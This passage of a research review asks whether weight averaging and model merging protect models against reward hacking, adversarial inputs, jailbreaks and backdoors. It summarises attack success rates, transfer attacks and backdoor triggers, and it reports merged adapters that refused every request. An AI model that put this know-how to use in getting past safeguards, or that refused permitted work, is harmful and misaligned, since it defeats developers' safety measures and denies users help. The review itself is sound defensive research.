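It is less clear whether Google still uses the methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes the post-training of its newest open models as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers. It does not mention WARM or WARP, even in the references. Eight of the ten people who wrote the WARP paper are among Gemma 4's core contributors. Given this overlap and the similar post-training, some form of averaging probably remains in the pipeline, but Google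 has not confirmed it.

Google's use of the methods in Gemma 3 shows that they are practical at scale. Google trained the extra reward models and policies, merged them, and released the result in several sizes. It presumably judged the benefits worth the additional training.

Google has not published a comparison with and without averaging, so its adoption does not show that averaging reduced exploitation. The ablations for Gemma 3, experiments that change one part of a system at a time, focus on the architecture and on vision. The 27-billion-parameter model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers, rose from 1220 for Gemma 2 to 1338 for Gemma 3, but Google had also changed the architecture, the training data, the distillation from a larger model and the reward functions. On a later version of the leaderboard, Gemma 4's 31-billion-parameter model was rated 1451, against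 1366 for Gemma 3, and Google DeepMind also measured large improvements in content safety. None of these results isolates the effect of averaging from that of the other changes.

Google may also have chosen averaging for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. WARP's stated aims include preserving what the model learned in pretraining, and its strongest benchmark gains were in mathematics. To measure averaging's effect on reward hacking, Google would have to train the same model twice with equal computation, once with averaging and once with a single reward model and a single policy, and track an independent measure of quality in both runs past the point where reward hacking normally begins.

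## Experiments with adversarial inputs to classifiers

An attacker who searches for a single input that makes the model fail is a harder test than a policy in training, and researchers have measured this kind of search most carefully on image classifiers. The attacker may change each pixel only slightly and succeeds if a correct label becomes a wrong one, so the rules and the result are clear. This evidence is indirect because most of the experiments use images and networks with fewer than 300 million parameters, and an attacker who writes prompts for a chat model has much more freedom than one who adjusts pixels.

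The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, while keeping it within a permitted distance of the original. No practical attack is certain to find the permitted image with the highest loss, so a weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports a network with 71.08% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack but only 60.63% against a stronger set of attacks.

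### Averaging during adversarial training

Gowal and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to study how weight averaging affects robustness. They adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against an attacker who could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Keeping a moving average of the weights during a single training run raised robust accuracy by 1.41 percentage points, from about 50.8%. With 500,000 extra training images, it raised robust accuracy by 0.73 points, from about 58.4%. Ten baseline networks differed by only about a quarter of a point, so the gains are probably not due to chance. Without the extra images, averaging helped about as much as TRADES, a training loss designed for robustness, which added 1.11 points.

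The averaged network also stayed near its best robust accuracy for about 25 passes through the training data, so stopping at slightly the wrong time reduces that accuracy less. The averaged reward models in WARM have the same advantage.

In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) investigated why weight averaging helps. In adversarial training, robust accuracy often starts to fall on test images while it is still rising on training images. The team prevented this with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. They then compared three snapshots from a single training run. The snapshots had nearly the same robust accuracy, but they made different errors. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot failed under attack on an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly. Averaging can reduce errors of this kind.

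With CutMix, combining the predictions of two independently trained networks gave 56.35% robust accuracy, 3.82 points more than one network alone. A moving average of the weights from a single training run reached 57.50%. Without CutMix, later snapshots were less robust, and averaging over too long a period lowered robust accuracy. Differences between snapshots are therefore useful only if the snapshots are about equally robust.

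### Combining different kinds of robustness

Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested something closer to an ordinary model soup than a moving average. They trained a classifier adversarially against one kind of attack, fine-tuned copies of it against other kinds, and averaged the weights. The attacks differed in how they limited the change to an image:

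- An $\ell_\infty$ attack limits the change to each pixel, so the attacker can alter the whole image slightly.
- An $\ell_2$ attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.
- An $\ell_1$ attack limits the sum of the changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot.

Interpolating between two of these models gradually traded one kind of robustness for the other. When the attacks were similar, some averages resisted an attack better than the model trained against it. On CIFAR-10, giving the $\ell_\infty$ model a weight of 0.9 and its $\ell_2$ fine-tune a weight of 0.1 produced the greatest robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On ImageNet, the best weight for the $\ell_\infty$ model was above 1, so the best combination extrapolated away from the $\ell_2$ model and was not an ordinary average.

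Croce and colleagues also measured the share of CIFAR-10 images that a classifier labelled correctly under all three attacks. The best weight average labelled 42.0% correctly, compared with 47.2% for a model trained on the three attacks together. Averaging was more flexible because they could change the balance between the attacks without further training. But a developer who knows the attacks in advance and is able to train on them together would get a more robust model by doing so.

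All the models in those averages had some robustness from their common starting point. In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) averaged the weights of an adversarially trained model and an ordinary one. Both were vision transformers with 86 million parameters, trained separately on ImageNet. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255.

| Weight of the ordinary model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
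|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| 0.1 | 28.72% | 8.56% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 78.56% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 82.64% | 0.00% |

Giving the ordinary model a weight of 0.1 removed most of the robustness. But the averaged model also lost its ability to classify unaltered images, and with equal weights its accuracy was close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The main cause is probably that the two models had no shared training, so their weights did not correspond. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if an ordinary and a robust model were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

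Averaging worked once the two models shared most of their weights. The team trained one network on both ordinary and attacked images but kept two versions of a single 768-parameter component, one for each kind of image. With the ordinary version, the network classified 83.76% of unaltered images correctly. With the adversarial version, it had 52.19% robust accuracy. Averages of the two versions gave a smooth trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy, and the midpoint classified 81.49% of unaltered images correctly. A prediction ensemble gave a better trade-off but took twice the computation. Averaging was useful for choosing a compromise between the two kinds of accuracy, but it did not make the network more robust than the adversarial version.

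### Text classifiers

Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, found a similar pattern with text. They fine-tuned the language models BERT and RoBERTa on five classification tasks and used six attacks that replaced words or altered characters. They combined ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers by averaging either all their weights or only their adapters, which are small trained modules added to a frozen pretrained model. The table gives RoBERTa's mean accuracy over the five tasks for the four attacks that replaced words.

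| Method | Unaltered text | Attacked text |
|---|---|---|
| Training on unaltered text only | 91.7% | 49.7% |
| Training on attacked text only | 55.7% | 69.8% |
| Training on both | 89.8% | 65.6% |
| Average of whole models | 77.1% | 59.8% |
| Average of adapters | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| AdpMixup | 91.6% | 71.4% |

Averaging whole models did worse than joint training on both kinds of text, while averaging adapters did slightly better. Nguyen and Le's method, AdpMixup, did best. It chooses new mixing weights for each input, based on how uncertain the ordinary and adversarial classifiers are about that input, so it is not a single averaged model. Its advantage over a plain average of adapters therefore comes from adjusting the mixture, which takes extra computation at test time.

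Plain averaging got worse as the number of known attacks grew. An adapter was trained for each known attack, and the average was tested on other attacks that replaced words. Between one known attack and three, its accuracy fell from 64.7% to 59.8% on attacked text and from 90.6% to 76.4% on unaltered text. Over the same range, joint training's accuracy on attacked text rose from 60.4% to 64.0%. Each adapter probably learned a protection that the others lacked, and averaging diluted it.

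These figures probably overstate how well the averages would resist an attacker who targeted them. The classifier trained only on attacked text was more accurate on attacked text than on unaltered text. A direct attack would be unlikely to produce this result, because an attacker can always leave a text alone if the classifier already gets it wrong. The attacked texts were therefore probably made in advance, and the experiment tested whether they still worked on the averaged models.

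### Why robust members matter

In every case where averaging produced a robust classifier, at least one of the averaged models had been adversarially trained. The clearest gains over a single robust model came when all of them had. Models trained in the ordinary way have very little robustness to contribute to an average. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), the original CLIP model classified 65.43% of unaltered flower photographs correctly, but a ten-step PGD attack reduced this to 0.00%. Its accuracy under attack was also zero on datasets of cars and aircraft.

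A rough calculation suggests why averaging adds little in such cases. Let $m$ be the amount by which the correct label's score leads the strongest wrong label's, and let $g$ be the gradient of this lead with respect to the image. If the classifier is approximately linear near the image, an attacker who can change each colour value by $\epsilon$ reduces the lead by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$, where $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The attack succeeds when

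$$\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1 > m .$$

Suppose the averaged model behaves like a prediction ensemble, so that its gradient is the mean of the members' gradients. If the members have identical gradients, averaging leaves the left-hand side unchanged. If the gradients are unrelated and of equal size, averaging $M$ of them reduces the left-hand side by a factor of about $\sqrt{M}$. With six members and the same lead, the attacker would need a change about 2.4 times as large.

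An ordinary classifier often favours the correct class by so little, compared with how far an attacker can shift its scores, that this reduction would prevent few misclassifications. Adversarial training brings these two quantities closer together, so a modest reduction can decide whether the attack succeeds. The actual protection should usually be smaller than this estimate, because real classifiers are not linear and fine-tunes of one model probably have related gradients.

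### Transfer attacks on merged classifiers

Gangwal and Sharma (2025), in *Merge Now, Regret Later*, tested whether merging protects against adversarial images when none of the merged models has had adversarial training. Earlier work on backdoors, hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a model, had suggested that merging alone gives robustness. In Gangwal and Sharma's scenario, a company downloads several fine-tuned models, merges them and offers the result as an image-moderation service. The attacker cannot see the merged model, but has either the public pretrained model or one of the fine-tuned models, and uses it to develop the adversarial images.

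The members were seven copies of CLIP, each fine-tuned on a different dataset: cars, handwritten digits, satellite images, traffic signs, house numbers, aerial scenes or textures. The team merged them by plain averaging and by three other methods:

- Task arithmetic adds a scaled sum of the members' weight changes to the pretrained model.
- TIES-Merging does the same after removing small changes and resolving conflicts over their direction.
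- AdaMerging learns how much of each member's change to use.

They tested each method with and without representation surgery, an extra step that brings the merged model's internal features closer to those of the models it was merged from. This made eight methods, which they tested on seven datasets against six attacks, for a total of 336 settings. Five attacks used gradients, and the sixth repeatedly queried the merged model. The attacker could usually change each colour value by up to 16/255, four times the limit that Rebuffi and colleagues used on ImageNet.

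The main measure was relative success, which is an attack's success rate on the merged models divided by its success rate on the model used to develop the attack. With the strongest gradient attack, NI-FGSM, relative success averaged 98.51%. Averages over the seven datasets, calculated from the published results, show how much relative success depends on the attack.

| Attack | Relative success when developed on the pretrained model | Relative success when developed on a member |
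|---|---|---|
| NI-FGSM, many steps with momentum | 100% | 97% |
| PGD, many steps from a random start | 84% | 96% |
| I-FGSM, many steps | 77% | 93% |
| FGSM, one step | 83% | 95% |
| TI-FGSM, with a smoothed gradient | 35% | 79% |

The averages for the pretrained model also combine very different results across datasets. On textures, NI-FGSM changed the pretrained model's prediction for only 33% of images but changed the merged models' predictions for 63%, a relative success of 194% that raises the average considerably. On handwritten digits, relative success was 56%. Attacks developed on a member were much more consistent, and almost always worked nearly as well on the merged model.

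Gangwal and Sharma concluded that plain averaging was the most vulnerable of the four merging methods. They describe their test of this as exploratory because they ran it after noticing the pattern in their data. The conclusion depends mainly on attacks developed on the pretrained model. Using NI-FGSM, these attacks changed 76% of the plain average's predictions, compared with 64% to 69% for the other three methods without representation surgery. When the attacker used one of the models being merged instead, all four methods were within about 1.5 percentage points of each other, and AdaMerging was more vulnerable than plain averaging under four of the five gradient attacks.

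The single fine-tuned models are a better comparison for judging averaging as a defence. NI-FGSM attacks developed on the pretrained model changed 50% of the predictions of the model fine-tuned for the relevant dataset, against 76% for the plain average, and with PGD the figures were 29% and 75%. In this experiment, averaging made the classifier considerably more vulnerable to an attacker who had only the public pretrained model.

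Gangwal and Sharma attribute the plain average's vulnerability to the direction of its gradient. This gradient should lie near the centre of the members' gradients, and so point in a similar direction to the gradient of the model the attacker uses. They measured the similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The mean was 0.083 for plain averaging and 0.009 for the other methods. The difference was statistically significant, but both values are small, so gradient alignment may be only part of the explanation.

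Two further tests used targeted attacks, which try to make the classifier give a particular wrong label. NI-FGSM achieved this on almost every image when attacking a member directly, and the same images fooled the plain average 81% of the time. Targeted attacks developed on the pretrained model almost never worked on the merged models, but the same was true of the single fine-tuned models.

The query attack was the only direct attack on the merged models. It allowed 500 queries per image and changed about 85% of the plain average's predictions, compared with about 82% for the single fine-tuned models. The published percentages suggest that the merged models were tested on only a few dozen images per dataset, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that averaging made a direct attack harder.

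### How far this applies to models fine-tuned for one task

Most proposals to use averaging as a defence involve models fine-tuned for the same task. Gangwal and Sharma instead averaged seven models, each fine-tuned for a different task, so plain averaging kept only a seventh of each task's weight change. The averaged model's mean accuracy was 66%, compared with 93% for the individual fine-tuned models and 46% for the pretrained model. It therefore remained similar to the pretrained model, which helps explain why attacks developed on the pretrained model transferred so well.

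Averaging models fine-tuned for the same task should lose less of what they learned than averaging models fine-tuned for different tasks, because all the weight changes serve the same task. The average could still lie closer to the pretrained model than its members do. In WARP, the weight changes of policies trained on the same task were almost at right angles to each other, and the plain average of $M$ perpendicular changes of equal length is only $1/\sqrt{M}$ as long as each of them.

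Another possible problem is that the team counted any changed prediction as a success, even if the classifier had already been wrong about the image. This favours the single models, which made few mistakes before the attack. Assuming that accuracy was similar on the attacked images, the published figures limit how much this matters. Even if NI-FGSM, developed on the pretrained model, changed all of the plain average's wrong predictions, it must also have changed at least 64% of the correct ones. For the single models, that share is at most 54%, even if every changed prediction had been correct. The counting rule therefore cannot explain why the average was more vulnerable than a single model. It could explain the ranking of the merging methods, because their possible ranges overlap.

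An attack developed on one member probably also works on the average when all the members were fine-tuned on the same task. Neyshabur and colleagues found that copies of one model fine-tuned on the same task tend to make the same mistakes, and the members of such an average should be more alike than CLIP models trained on cars and house numbers. If so, an attack on one member should transfer at least as well as it did here. Keeping the members private would make this attack harder, but secrecy would also help a prediction ensemble or a single fine-tuned model.

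None of these experiments directly attacked an average of ordinary fine-tunes for one task and compared it with the individual models. A fair comparison would give the attacker full access to each model, set the same limit on changes to the image, and count only correct predictions that the attack made wrong. It would also need to test small changes, because nearly every model without adversarial training fails at 16/255, which would hide any modest protection from averaging.

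## Experiments with jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt gets a chat model to answer a request that it would normally refuse. If averaging defended against jailbreaks, such prompts would be harder to find for the averaged model than for the models that went into it. Several studies report large drops in harmful answers after merging chat models, but most of these drops come from other steps in the procedure or from restoring refusals that fine-tuning had weakened. In the one study that directly attacked both the merged models and the two models combined in each, merging gave no consistent protection.

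### Merging with a critic model

*Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Gallego, 2024) combines weight averaging with self-critique, in which a model answers a prompt, lists what is harmful in its answer and rewrites it. The experiments used two chat models, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. Gallego averaged each in equal parts with a critic, a version of the same model fine-tuned to judge text quality.

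The test prompts combined harmful requests with jailbreak texts from internet forums. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, classified each final answer as harmful or not. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded.

| Defence | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 70% |
| Averaging with the critic, no rewriting | 88% | 79% |
| Self-critique, no averaging | 79% | 10% |
| Critique written by the separate critic model | 54% | 4% |
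| Averaging and self-critique | 21% | 0% |

Averaging alone lowered the jailbreak success rate by 3 percentage points for Mistral and raised it by 9 for Mixtral. It made a large difference only when the model also criticized and rewrote its answers. When Mistral did this, the rate was 79% without averaging and 21% with it. The critic's training probably explains much of this difference, since using the critic as a separate model also helped. The averaged Mistral model's score on school mathematics problems also rose, from 14% to 35%, so it may have become better at following the rewriting instructions for reasons that have little to do with safety.

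Gallego then trained the 7-billion-parameter models to give the safer answer straight away, by teaching them to prefer the rewritten answer over the original for each of 468 adversarial instructions. Afterwards, the jailbreak texts used in training succeeded 2% of the time on new requests, against both the ordinary Mistral model and the averaged one. Jailbreak texts not used in training succeeded 6% of the time against the ordinary model and 2% against the averaged one. For a different kind of attack, the rates were 10% and 2%.

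Training on rewritten answers therefore accounts for nearly all of the fall from 91%, while averaging accounts for at most a few percentage points on unfamiliar attacks. This contribution may be indirect, because Gallego suspects that the averaged model had produced better training data. The test was also mild, because nobody had optimized the forum texts against the averaged models.

### Restoring refusals that fine-tuning weakened

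Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tried to undo this damage by averaging the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the safety-aligned model it came from. The merged model keeps a share $\lambda$ of the weight change from fine-tuning. WARP applies the same interpolation to its merged policies.

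They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of four tasks with three random seeds, and chose $\lambda$ by performance on the task. They then gave the models two sets of harmful requests and used a classifier to count the harmful answers. The table shows the results for the harder set, which has 330 requests. The last column is for Model Stock, which merges all three fine-tunes with the starting model.

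| Task | Starting model | Fine-tuned | Merged with the start | Three fine-tunes merged with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1.2% | 14.8% | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Medical advice | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Writing code | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% | 7.0% |
| Using software tools | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

Merging removed most of the damage on the medical task and kept all of the improvement in medical answers. The best $\lambda$ for this task was about 0.5 to 0.6. Models merged with two other methods, including spherical interpolation, did much worse and gave harmful answers to about 24% of the requests.

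Merging three fine-tunes gave fewer harmful answers than merging one on three of the four tasks. This comparison is the part of the study closest to an ordinary model soup, but it is weak evidence that the extra fine-tunes helped, because the merges of three also had task scores closer to the starting model's. They may have been safer only because they kept less of the fine-tuning.

Farn and colleagues report the share of harmful answers as an attack success rate, but they used fixed requests and did not run an optimizer to find wording that would get past the merged model. The starting model already refused nearly all of these requests. Fine-tuning weakened its refusals, and interpolation partly reversed this. The result is useful to a developer who wants to add a skill without losing safety training, but it gives no reason to expect the merged model to withstand a search that would defeat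 the starting model.

The result for Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit this account so neatly. The merged model gave harmful answers to 1.9% of the requests, compared with 5.9% for the starting model and 9.8% for the fine-tuned one. Merging can apparently lower the rate below that of both models, at least on fixed requests.

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) helps explain why interpolation can restore so much safety. It describes a "safety basin" around each aligned model tested. Small random changes to the weights left the model safe, but beyond a certain distance its safety collapsed almost like a step function. If fine-tuning has moved a model just outside the basin, halving the change in weights could bring it back inside. However, the safety basin, like the flatness of averaged networks, describes tolerance to changed weights rather than to hostile prompts.

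Interpolation can also make a model less safe, depending on which two models it combines. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merging each of two instruction-tuned models with its own pretrained version, which had no safety training to restore, worsened its score on a test of toxic text to near the pretrained model's level.

### Moving averages during fine-tuning

Developers can also try to prevent the loss of safety during fine-tuning. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama models on harmless instruction data and argued that poor training settings cause much of this loss. Choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps cut unsafe responses to adversarial prompts from 16% to about 5%, without averaging. They identified unsafe responses by searching for keywords, a crude measure that can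 count an evasive or useless answer as unsafe.

Kwak and colleagues then added a moving average of the weights during fine-tuning. They say it kept training stable and preserved the original model's safety, and they report better results than existing methods that need extra safety data. The fall from 16% to 5% came from the training settings, so it doesn't measure the effect of the moving average.

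The moving average probably works for much the same reason as interpolation. It lags behind the model in training, so it stays closer to the starting weights, where the refusals are intact. Like other averages over a single run, it is a poor test of whether separate fine-tunes can cancel out each other's weaknesses.

### Direct attacks on interpolated models

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Skills Meet Safety* that counting a model's refusals of fixed requests does not predict how it fares under attack. They added a mathematics fine-tune to several aligned chat models, in varying proportions, and attacked the merged models directly. One merge, based on Gemma 2 9B, gave harmful answers to only 2% of plain requests, but well-known jailbreak templates succeeded against it 60% of the time. The templates worked 64% of the time on the original Gemma model, so the merge had inherited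 the weakness.

For three of the models, a gradient-based attack was run with the same budget on the aligned starting model, the mathematics fine-tune and two points between them in weight space. The next table gives the success rates on 50 harmful requests.

| Share of the fine-tuning change kept | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 48% | 22% | 50% |
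| 0.2 | 38% | 6% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 12% | 54% |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 36% | 10% | 56% |

This experiment is the closest in the literature to a fair comparison between an averaged model and the models that went into it. For Qwen and Llama, one of the intermediate averages had a lower attack success rate than both of the models being averaged, as one would expect if averaging protected against attack. For Mistral, neither intermediate average had a lower rate than the starting model.

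The differences are too small to rely on. With 50 requests, the 95% interval is 17% to 42% for Qwen's lowest rate and 24% to 50% for the fine-tuned model. Ma and colleagues also think the rates below the starting model's are largely an artefact of scoring, mostly on requests for copyrighted text.

The apparent advantage also mostly disappears under the jailbreak templates. The following rates are for merges that kept 0.6 of the fine-tuning change.

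| Model | Starting model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 14% |

Three of the merges did slightly better than their starting models, and one did considerably worse. For the larger Qwen model, the two attacks gave opposite results. The gradient-based attack succeeded 20% of the time on the starting model and 10% on the merge, so merging would have looked effective if judged by that attack alone, but the other attack succeeded more often on the merge.

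The choice of starting model made a bigger difference than merging. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 20% and 17% of plain requests, but the gradient-based attack succeeded about twice as often on Qwen. A longer search raised the rate for a Qwen merge to 40% and left the corresponding Llama merge at 12%. This suggests that resistance to jailbreaks depends heavily on pretraining and the original safety training, which all the models in a merge have in common.

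### Combining several safety-trained models

Interpolating a fine-tuned model with its starting model involves only one fine-tune, so it cannot test what happens when several separately trained models have different gaps in their refusals. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) came closer by fine-tuning six copies of Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, each in a different language and with 15% safety data. They merged the copies with TIES-Merging rather than a plain average.

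The merged model produced up to 6.6% less harmful output than a single model trained on all six languages together, with GPT-4 as the judge. It was also slightly better at general tasks. A merge of only the English, French and Spanish models was safer and better at general tasks than the merge of all six. Aakanksha and colleagues attribute this to interference between languages.

Plain averaging did less well in a related experiment, which combined a model trained only on safety data with one trained only on general data. The averaged model produced 49.1% less harmful output than the original Aya model, while a single model trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data produced 56.6% less. The theory would predict this loss, since only one of the two averaged models had learned from the safety data. All these tests used a fixed set of harmful prompts that people had written in English and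 the team had translated, so they don't show how well merging or joint training would resist an attacker who adapts.

He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *Locket*, describe a system that lets a company lock features of a chatbot, such as mathematics or database queries, for customers who have not paid for them. For each feature, they trained an adapter that makes the model refuse. They trained each adapter against an adversary by finding, at every training step, changes to the model's internal activations that would stop it refusing, then training it to refuse despite those changes. To lock several features at once, they added the adapters together and scaled down the sum wherever it became too strong.

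Four published jailbreak methods succeeded at most 5% of the time against the individual adapters. They succeeded 12% to 97% of the time against models locked with a password, which is the older approach. But He and colleagues attacked only models with one adapter. They argued that a prompt that gets past one lock also works when other locks are present. The low rates therefore show the value of adversarial training, but not whether merging made the locks stronger or weaker.

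When He and colleagues tried ordinary merging methods, the combined adapters often made the model refuse everything, including requests for features the customer had paid for. In the worst cases it only repeated "sorry". Such a model would have scored almost perfectly, because they counted an attack as successful when the response contained no refusal phrase. In any test of this kind, a low attack success rate is good evidence of robustness only if the model still answers harmless requests.

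Locket also adds its adapters instead of averaging them, so we can learn little from it about plain averages. In Nguyen and Le's experiments, plain averages did worse as the adapters covered more kinds of attack.

More recently, *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested merges whose members were all safety-aligned. Prompts optimized on some merged models often worked on unseen merges of the same base model, but much less often on the unmerged fine-tunes. This difference doesn't establish that merging creates the weakness, because the prompts had been optimized on merges. Prompts optimized on the fine-tunes might have worked less often on the merges. As with the transfer attacks on image classifiers, the result shows that an attacker can succeed without access to the exact merged model. One would also expect this result if the members share errors from pretraining,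 which averaging leaves in place.

### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published the most informative experiment, which would be to directly attack both an average of several safety-trained models and each of those models, with equal effort. The models would need the same safety training and differ only in details such as random seed or data order. An attacker should need a longer search to defeat the average than a single model if each model had its own gaps in its refusals, but a search of about the same length if the models shared gaps that came from pretraining or the safety data.

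The two attacks on Qwen2.5 14B gave conflicting results, which shows why such an experiment would need several kinds of attack. Averaging might make gradients harder to follow without making the model safer, in which case a gradient-based search would fail where a simple template succeeded. The experiment would also need attacks optimized separately against each of the fine-tuned models, because reusing prompts optimized against the averaged model would repeat the problem in the comparison by Zhe and colleagues.

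The experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 40% to 30%, a simple comparison needs about 350 harmful requests per model, seven times as many as Ma and colleagues used for their gradient-based attack. Testing every model on the same requests would reduce this number somewhat. The experiment should also test the averaged model on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, to check that it hasn't become safer by refusing more requests of every kind.

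## Averaging when one fine-tune has been tampered with

An attacker can also act before the merge by changing the weights or training data of one member, usually to plant a backdoor. A backdoored model gives an output the attacker chose when the input contains a trigger, which may be a rare word or an odd sentence structure. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests rarely expose the backdoor. Averaging has reduced backdoors much more than it has reduced jailbreaks of merged chat models. But in most of the backdoor experiments the attacker had not planned for the merge, and the protection depends on the other members not sharing the backdoor.

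### How averaging dilutes a backdoor

A linear network with two layers shows how the output changes when one member's weight change enters a uniform average at $1/M$ of its size. Suppose the pretrained network computes $W_2W_1x$, the attacker changes the layers of one member by $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, and the other members stay at the pretrained weights. The average then computes

$$W_2W_1x + \frac{1}{M}\big(W_2\,\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2\,W_1\big)x + \frac{1}{M^2}\,\Delta W_2\,\Delta W_1\,x .$$

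The last term is a product of two small changes. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the corresponding term in the attention layers of RoBERTa-large at less than 4% of the total change. A backdoor should therefore shrink roughly in proportion to $1/M$. This is a smaller reduction than the toy model of features gives for something only one member learned, which shrinks in proportion to $1/M^2$.

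Even this weaker dilution can stop an attack on a classifier, because the trigger has to outweigh the evidence for the correct label. Suppose that on a triggered input, $k$ tampered members each favour the attacker's label by $a$, and the other $M-k$ members each favour the correct label by $m$. If the averaged model's scores are close to the mean of the members' scores, the attack succeeds only when

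$$k\,a > (M-k)\,m .$$

If one member has been tampered with, $a$ must exceed $m$ in an average of two members and $5m$ in an average of six. A member with a different backdoor counts as clean here because it never learned to react to this trigger.

### Experiments with separate backdoors

Arora, He and colleagues (2024) were the first to propose merging as a defence against backdoors, in *Here's a Free Lunch*. They fine-tuned BERT on four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), spotting offensive posts (OLID), sorting news by topic (AG News) and deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). For each task they trained five tampered models, each with a different kind of trigger in 20% of its training examples, and averaged them with one clean model. The table shows the share of triggered texts that received the attacker's label, averaged over the five triggers.

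| Task | Single tampered model | Average of six models | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% |
| OLID | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% |
| AG News | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| QNLI | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% |

The clean model also mislabels some of the altered texts, so its rate is above zero and is roughly the lowest a defence could reach. Averaging came within about 11 percentage points of that rate on every task, and mean accuracy on unaltered text changed by one point or less.

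Including the clean model in the average helped little. On SST-2, a trigger made of rare letter strings worked 17.3% of the time against an average of the five tampered models, and 12.7% of the time when the average also included the clean model. It worked 59.3% of the time against an average of only the clean model and the model with that trigger. The number of models without the trigger mattered more than whether any of them was entirely clean.

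Arora and colleagues also averaged the SST-2 model containing the rare-string trigger with clean models trained on other collections of reviews. With one clean model, the trigger worked 78% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the collection. With two, it worked 22% to 54% of the time, and with three, 13%. The inequality above predicts this kind of steep fall. It also helps explain why averaging failed in another test, which combined a tampered model trained for nine passes through the data with a clean one trained for three. The attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time, probably because longer training had strengthened the tampered model's response to the trigger.

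The defence also worked on larger models. On SST-2 and QNLI, averaging cut the rare-string trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to between 5% and 9% for RoBERTa-large, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In a test of text generation, a trigger made a model produce a malicious string 98.5% of the time, and merging with a clean model cut this to 2.0%. The merged model's scores on four ordinary benchmarks fell between those of the clean and tampered models, so a developer who already had the clean model would have lost performance by merging.

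Averaging two models protects less reliably than averaging more. Li and colleagues averaged pairs of RoBERTa-large models with different backdoors on SST-2, and the mean attack success rate ranged from 20.5% to 62.2%, depending on the pair. With three different backdoors, it ranged from 9.2% to 20.7%. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), attack success under uniform averaging fell from about 92% with two models to 0% with seven.

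### Backdoors that several members share

If every member has the same change $\Delta$, the average has it too, at full size. If half the members share a trigger, the attack succeeds whenever $a$ exceeds $m$, however many members there are. Li and colleagues tested averages of four models, made up of two pairs, where the models in each pair had the same backdoor. The attack success rates matched those for averages of two models to the first decimal place. This suggests that they included each model twice, in which case the result would follow from arithmetic and would not be evidence about separately trained models.

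Li and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers are more informative. They averaged six pairs of tampered models. In five pairs, the success rate of at least one trigger fell to about 10%, roughly the rate for a clean model. In the sixth, both triggers still worked 39.5% of the time. The two triggers' success rates also matched under two other merging methods, so the triggers were probably almost the same. When they averaged each model in this pair with a clean one instead, the rates were 19.4% and 10.1%. A shared trigger therefore seems to have survived averaging better. It still worked much less often than in the original models (96.3% and 89.4%), perhaps because separately trained models encode the same trigger somewhat differently.

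Members can share a backdoor even if their publishers didn't coordinate, because the publishers may have used the same poisoned public dataset or started from the same tampered checkpoint. Arora and colleagues tested a backdoor planted in pretrained weights that survives later fine-tuning on clean data. Averaging removed it when the average included models fine-tuned from the ordinary version of BERT. If all the members had started from the tampered weights, there would have been no clean weights to dilute the backdoor.

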